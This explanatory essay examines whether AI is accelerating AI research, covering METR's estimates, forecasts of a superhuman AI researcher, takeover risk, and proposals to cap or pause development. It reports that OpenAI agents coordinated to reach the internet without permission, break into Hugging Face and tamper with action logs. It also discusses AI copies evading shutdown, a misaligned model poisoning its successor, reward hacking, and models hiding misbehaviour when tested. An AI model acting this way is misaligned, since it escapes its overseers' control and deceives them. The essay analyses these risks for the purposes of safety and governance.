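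Choosing what to do next is closer to the skill that AI seems to lack. Anthropic looked for moments in real research sessions when a person had taken a wrong turn, and found 129. It showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the person had suggested the better step. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, these results don't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The rise is more informative than the level, though a judge from the same family of models might favour suggestions that resemble its own.

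Outside judges have been harder to please. In March 2026 *Nature* published an account of the AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. In 2025 its developers had sent three of its papers to a workshop at a machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent, and one scored well enough for acceptance before the developers withdrew it. Workshops accept weaker papers than the conferences that host them, so this showed that AI could produce passable research in one of three papers. In later shadow evaluations, Claude Opus 4.8 attempted the research behind two papers, and the papers' own authors rejected both attempts. Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the authors knew the problems thoroughly and are harder to impress than an automatic grader.

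Time horizons have been measured for far more models, though mostly on software tasks. Anthropic reports that in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks that take people about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks that take people an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks. METR estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure.

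*METR Time Horizons*, a forum analysis of METR's data from early 2026, estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, doubling roughly every three and a half months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024, when they doubled roughly every seven months. It attributes much of the faster growth to companies spending a rising share of their compute on reinforcement learning, and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027 because that share can't keep rising for long. If so, time horizons began to grow faster well before AI could have done much of the research, which is a reason not to treat every acceleration as a sign of self-improvement.

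### Whether the speed-up could sustain itself

The July 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues that distinguished several kinds of compute shortage also models the point at which AI-driven acceleration would become self-sustaining. Reaching that point depends on how much the next improvement in AI adds to the pace of research, which an estimate such as 1.7 can't show. METR published a summary of the paper, written by two of the people involved.

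Measuring how much AI speeds up a company's progress today doesn't show whether the company has a self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose two companies both progress 1.7 times as fast as they would without AI, and each doubling of software quality makes further improvements twice as hard to find. At the first company, a doubling lets AI and people together do 60% more research, so progress slows to 0.8 times its previous pace (1.6 ÷ 2). At the second, a doubling lets them do 150% more, so progress speeds up to 1.25 times its previous pace (2.5 ÷ 2), and the acceleration sustains itself.

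METR's trend since October 2025 is a straight line, steeper than the old one. A self-sustaining acceleration would eventually bend the line upwards, but one year of scores with wide error bars is not yet enough to distinguish a gentle curve from a straight line.

Even a straight line at twice the old slope requires AI to contribute more each year, because ideas get harder to find more quickly. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI give a rough idea of how much. Staff there grew 2.3-fold a year and the computing budget 3.7-fold. Suppose that labour and compute count equally and that those rates were just enough to keep software progress steady. To keep it going twice as fast with compute growing as before, labour would have to grow by

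2.3² × 3.7 ≈ 20-fold a year.

Hiring would supply a factor of 2.3, so AI would have to multiply each researcher's productivity by about 8.5 every year. Anthropic staff's estimates of how much AI helps them rose from a factor of 4 in March to about 12 by the autumn, a rate of six- or sevenfold a year. If these estimates were accurate, AI's help would be growing nearly fast enough to maintain the new pace, but not clearly fast enough to increase it.

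It would also be difficult to sustain. By Amdahl's law, if AI makes a researcher 12 times as fast, the work it doesn't speed up can be at most a twelfth of the original workload. Another 8.5-fold gain would require that share to fall below 1%. AI would then be doing practically everything, including choosing research directions, which it still does very little of at OpenAI. The next year or two should therefore be a fairly good test of whether the gains can continue. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the coming year, but Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis.

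### Another explanation for the trend

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's thread on LessWrong, gives a simpler explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. The leading models' scores on the public index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Epoch AI puts the rise since then at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason at length before answering. Nearly all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores kept rising at their old rate until late 2025, when they too began to rise about twice as fast.

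Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI agents doing research, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later than OpenAI, may explain both companies' accelerations. On this account, each company has sped up only once, without the second acceleration one would expect if AI were now driving progress.

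This explanation fits the public data well. It would also explain why METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when all developers are included, since the comparison period would then contain much of OpenAI's earlier acceleration. But Anthropic had released a reasoning model in February 2025, so the explanation works only if the large-scale training came several months later. METR also saw internal records of training compute and reinforcement learning, and still judged AI to be the main cause of the current pace, though it accepted that other causes mattered more at the start. Whether METR's judgement should outweigh nostalgebraist's argument depends on evidence that Anthropic removed.

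dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with different trend lines and found a middle position. A jump when Mythos arrived, followed by a slope 1.6 to 1.7 times the old one, fits about as well as METR's single steeper line. dprkay's own guess is that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and has reached 2 only recently. Two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring as a cause, and one of them thought it the biggest. Another favoured an explanation that Anthropic redacted, except to say that it wasn't AI.

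These readings would lower the estimate of AI's effect, perhaps by a lot, but not to zero. Agents that write most of a company's code and run many of its experiments have probably made some difference to its progress. On the public evidence alone, 1.3 is about as easy to defend as 1.7.

### The AI Futures Project moves its dates

The group behind the AI 2027 scenario took METR's figures more or less at face value. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that a pace 1.7 times the historical one is five months ahead of their scenario. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Roughly, this means that a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest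 progress in the group, had given a 50% chance that such a researcher would arrive before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

They reached these dates by several methods.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
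| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its work AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that each point on the capabilities index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson that assumes a software explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Use their full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

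In the last method, Lifland and colleagues use their model to simulate many possible futures, with different assumptions about things like how quickly ideas get harder to find. They discard every simulation in which AI isn't speeding progress up 1.7-fold in November 2026 and look at when the remaining ones produce a superhuman researcher. When they also require the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the date moves later, because most simulations that reach 1.7 had been accelerating faster than that.

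The six methods aren't independent, so their similar dates are weaker support than they appear. Most start from recent data on Anthropic's progress or its staff's impressions, so several of the dates would move together if nostalgebraist is right about the cause. Davidson's model assumes the explosion will happen, though its likelihood is disputed. Even the most aggressive version of the full model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November. The February date therefore comes from a small set of simulations that the group considered unlikely until recently.

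Such a surprising result could mean that the model was wrong, and Lifland and colleagues discuss several ways it might have been, or that the measurement was too high. They weren't the only ones surprised. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows these questions closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, though Mowshowitz himself thought the result had been obvious for some time. A forecaster who had expected 1.2 before reading METR's assessment should probably settle somewhere between the two and forecast a noticeably earlier date than before, but with a wide range around it.

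## What follows for human control, and proposals to set the pace

An intelligence explosion would be dangerous mainly because people correct their mistakes at a speed that hardly changes. However quickly AI improves, a company may need weeks to investigate a serious fault, and a legislature may need years to pass a law. But one well-known argument for worrying about AI doesn't depend on an explosion or on a system smarter than a person.

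### Outnumbered by copies

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky asks what would happen if AI systems with ordinary human skills worked together to overthrow humanity. He supposes that the first human-level system arrives around 2036. The compute used to train it could run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population and over 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces, including reserves. The copies could earn money to pay for running more copies.

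Karnofsky expects that by the time people try to switch off the servers, the copies will have found somewhere safe. They might pay or threaten people to rent servers for them, or break into their own company's systems and make it look as though they were still doing their jobs. They could then develop weapons or take over the computers that armies rely on. He admits that the details are speculative.

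His figure is more than ten times Chan and colleagues' central estimate of what OpenAI could run today, but the bigger weakness is that he assumes the copies would coordinate and doesn't argue for it. Copies might find it easy to coordinate because they share the same weights. If one copy would act against its operators in some situation, the others probably would too.

There is also some evidence from a hacking test. Chan and colleagues report that the 1,200 or so OpenAI agents that coordinated over a message board got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, write that agents in this summer's incidents debated, pressured one another, chose leaders and sacrificed themselves for others. They are promoting a book which argues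 that superhuman AI would kill everyone, so they are not neutral, but not all of these details support their case. A group that has to argue and apply pressure can also split, and one member might report the rest.

So copies can coordinate against their operators' wishes without anyone having planned it. But cheating on a test is very different from wanting to overthrow humanity, and the incident doesn't show that a far larger group would share that goal. Karnofsky also dismisses the hope that rival companies' AI systems would keep each other in check, since they might all side against people. That would require different models to cooperate, which is a bigger assumption than cooperation between copies of one model.

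### Threats that outrun defences

An intelligence explosion would leave society less time to adapt to new dangers, or to agree not to develop some technologies. Chan and colleagues think the worst cases are those in which AI speeds up a threat more than the defence against it. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to people one at a time. The order of advances could make this worse, for example if models could help make a biological weapon before companies had good safeguards against misuse.

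In computer security, attack and defence could both move as fast as AI can work, but people still slow the defence down. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks, and that fixing them quickly enough is now harder than finding them.

The need for experiments and specialised materials would slow many threats, just as it would slow useful technology, and Chan and colleagues accept that this may leave more time to respond. That is reassuring about weapons that need a new factory, but much less so about attacks that need only a computer.

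### Flaws passed to successors

As AI takes over AI research, people will make fewer of the decisions, so they will have fewer chances to notice faults and may lose the expertise to understand them. Anthropic's staff already struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. The company now uses a Claude-based reviewer to check proposed changes, and calculates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This check is useful, but the reviewer may miss the same mistakes that Claude misses when writing the code.

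An AI system that does research could accidentally pass a flaw to its successor. It might write the successor's training problems and mark the answers. If it tends to exploit loopholes in tests, it may set tests with similar loopholes, and training would then reward the successor for exploiting them. Chan and colleagues also worry that a misaligned system, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, could deliberately "poison" its successor's development. It might hide examples that teach its own goals among billions of harmless ones.

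Flaws build up if each generation of models adds more of them than it removes. Suppose a model misbehaves in one task out of 10,000. If that rate doubles with each generation, the tenth successor will misbehave in about one task out of ten. If it halves, the figure will be about one in ten million. Anthropic considers both directions possible. Rare misbehaviour might become more common and harder to understand until people lost control, or the models might find solutions that people haven't, or be wise enough to stop. Anthropic adds that people may be unable to build the tools needed to find out which was happening. Without those tools, a falling rate of detected misbehaviour could mean either that models were misbehaving less or that they were hiding it better.

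The most hopeful reply is that copies can also do safety research, as Claude agents did in Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models. But safety is harder to check than speed. Anyone can time a program, but a model that behaves well in tests may only have learned to recognise when it is being tested. So even if AI speeds up safety research, it may well speed up research with easily measured results more.

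### The erosion of checks on power

States, companies and branches of government can restrain one another only while none can vastly out-think the rest. Chan and colleagues worry that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that its rivals might threaten or attack it first to prevent this. People with secret access to the best model could use it to manipulate important decision-makers. Anyone seizing power today also needs many officials and soldiers to cooperate, and automation would weaken this check by letting machines do their work.

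These advantages might not last if rivals could quickly copy the technology. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. But if the leader were progressing at ten times today's pace, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. Wider access also adds risk, because each additional organisation with a dangerous system could misuse it or lose control of it.

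### Time to correct mistakes

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and METR and Redwood Research published an investigation in August. If progress is gradual, developers can learn from such an incident before their models become much more capable. At ten times today's pace, a one-month investigation would span as much progress as ten months do now, and its findings might be about models that nobody used any more.

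Anthropic thinks AI will probably come to do most of the work of AI development while people still choose the direction and judge the results, which would let them reject a model or retrain it. If AI systems instead built their successors entirely by themselves, people would no longer run the laboratory and would mostly supervise and verify its work.

A gradual path can also end badly. In Karnofsky's main scenario, companies hand more and more of the economy to AI because it is profitable, and the AI systems behave well until they are strong enough to win against humans. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, describes a "point of no return" after which people can no longer change the outcome in practice, though he expects them to lose that ability gradually. More time helps only if people use it to look for problems and are willing to act on what they find.

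### How likely a takeover is

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks an AI takeover could happen soon. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that trying to stop them would be as hopeless as one person trying to stop the American military. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview published in November, he said the risk of a takeover in the next year was more like 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that in a Toronto lecture he called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

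These are one expert's judgements, given as a private citizen. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he changed his view partly because of hundreds of recent mathematical results and partly because of METR's finding at Anthropic, so doubts about that finding also apply to his estimate.

Other experts think the danger is greatly overstated. *Misaligned Catastrophe*, an online collection of estimates, lists a 2024 estimate of about 0% from the AI pioneer Yann LeCun. That estimate predates most of the evidence Christiano cites, and the list includes no reasoning for it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there is less reason to worry because people decide how much power to give AI systems. That is true of most uses of AI so far, but nobody gave OpenAI's agents permission to use the internet. Mowshowitz's view is between Christiano's and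 LeCun's. He thinks it is realistic but unlikely that humanity will pass the point of no return in 2027, and that some people are overreacting by expecting superintelligence that year.

### Whether developers could stop near human level

A company could build a system that matched skilled people, run many copies and choose not to train a more capable model. In practice, deciding where to stop would be hard, because AI is already superhuman at some tasks and still poor at others. The copies could also keep finding ways to run on less compute, so even a company that stopped training could end up with a much larger AI workforce.

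OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue in the company's essay *People must remain in control of the future* that keeping people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each one. In a short commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

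That is a little unfair, since a checkpoint can hold a company back for a long time if someone has the power to keep the checkpoint closed. But according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the essay names no outside verifier or government overseer, so OpenAI would apparently judge its own safeguards. OpenAI has at least shown that a temporary stop is possible. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its top models, "at a real competitive cost" by its own account.

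### Perplexity as a yardstick

A limit needs a measurement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes one based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. The model gives every possible next token a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

loss = the average of −ln(p) over the text, and perplexity = e^loss.

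A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values of both are better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's losses on a test set of internal code that the company keeps out of training. The perplexities are calculated from those losses.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity |
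|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 |
| First model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | About 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

He doesn't know what those abilities will be. He also expects today's methods of checking models to become less reliable, and models to get better at noticing when someone is testing them. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal at length. Companies would commit not to cross a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

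Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered by publishing his company's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. He agrees that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and considers loss an excellent research tool, but sees serious drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. According to The Rupture Brief, in his figures OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. A cap on loss would encourage companies to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, which can include cheating.

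Companies' losses also aren't comparable, because each company tests on its own code. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict. If a company cut every token in two, its loss per token would roughly halve, although its model would be no better. A company close to the limit could move its reported loss away from it by using longer tokens. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would solve this, but only if nobody trained on the text.

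Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much a cap could slow progress. Among openly available reasoning models with the same perplexity, capabilities still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If leading companies' models behave similarly, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Halving it would return a company that now improves its models twice as fast as before to its old pace. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to leading companies' models, and a cap would also encourage companies to put more effort into everything it didn't cover. Perplexity therefore looks more useful as one warning sign among several than as the limit itself.

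### Slowing down together

In June, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. It argued against stopping alone, saying that a pause by one company would mostly change who was in the lead, and that the least careful companies might catch up if the most careful ones slowed down.

An agreement to pause would be difficult to verify, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and use the same chips as ordinary computing. Inspectors have verified arms-control treaties, but those inspection systems took decades to build. A software explosion would be even harder to police, since it might not need a new data centre or an unusually large training run. Inspectors would have to know whether the chips were serving customers or running AI systems that do research. The agreement would also have to specify what starts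 a pause, what ends it and who decides.

Chan and colleagues suggest closer oversight of data centres that run automated AI research, ways to pause particular research jobs, and possibly limits on how much capabilities may rise in a given period. Anthropic has since moved in this direction, announcing in September that it plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk teams have. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has now proposed principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026) lists in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. They include evaluators of this kind and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

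The AI Futures Project doesn't think there is time to build a verification system first. Lifland and colleagues want the industry to pause, or at least slow down substantially, and governments to reach an international agreement afterwards. They expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and think companies are not on track to give it the intended goals. In their view, letting such a system improve itself would put people in an extremely bad position. Anthropic's condition could easily be met too late if they are right about the date, though there may be time to make a pause enforceable before anyone needs it if the system arrives five years later than they expect.

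Christiano thinks competition is a reason to pause. He wants developers to stop improving their algorithms now because their security is too poor to protect the results. Constantin reports his claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got far enough into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems to take most of their algorithmic work. If a rival can steal each advance, going faster doesn't secure a lead, and a rival using stolen methods could overtake a company that later slowed down for safety. He thinks fixing the security problems would take at least several months and possibly a year. This is a good case for improving security first, but a rival with its own ideas would still gain ground during the pause. Christiano admits that few people share his view.

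Delay would also have drawbacks. If AI would bring a cure a year sooner, a year's pause could lead to the deaths of people who would have received it in time. Altman and Brockman's reasons to keep building include new treatments and better defence against cyberattacks. However, a pause in development needn't stop anyone from using existing models. Anthropic expects major changes even if AI never improves again, and software developers would have time to repair the flaws already found by today's models. Governments could also abuse the power to enforce a pause. Chan and colleagues warn that a government with badly designed powers might slow down every company except the one it favoured.
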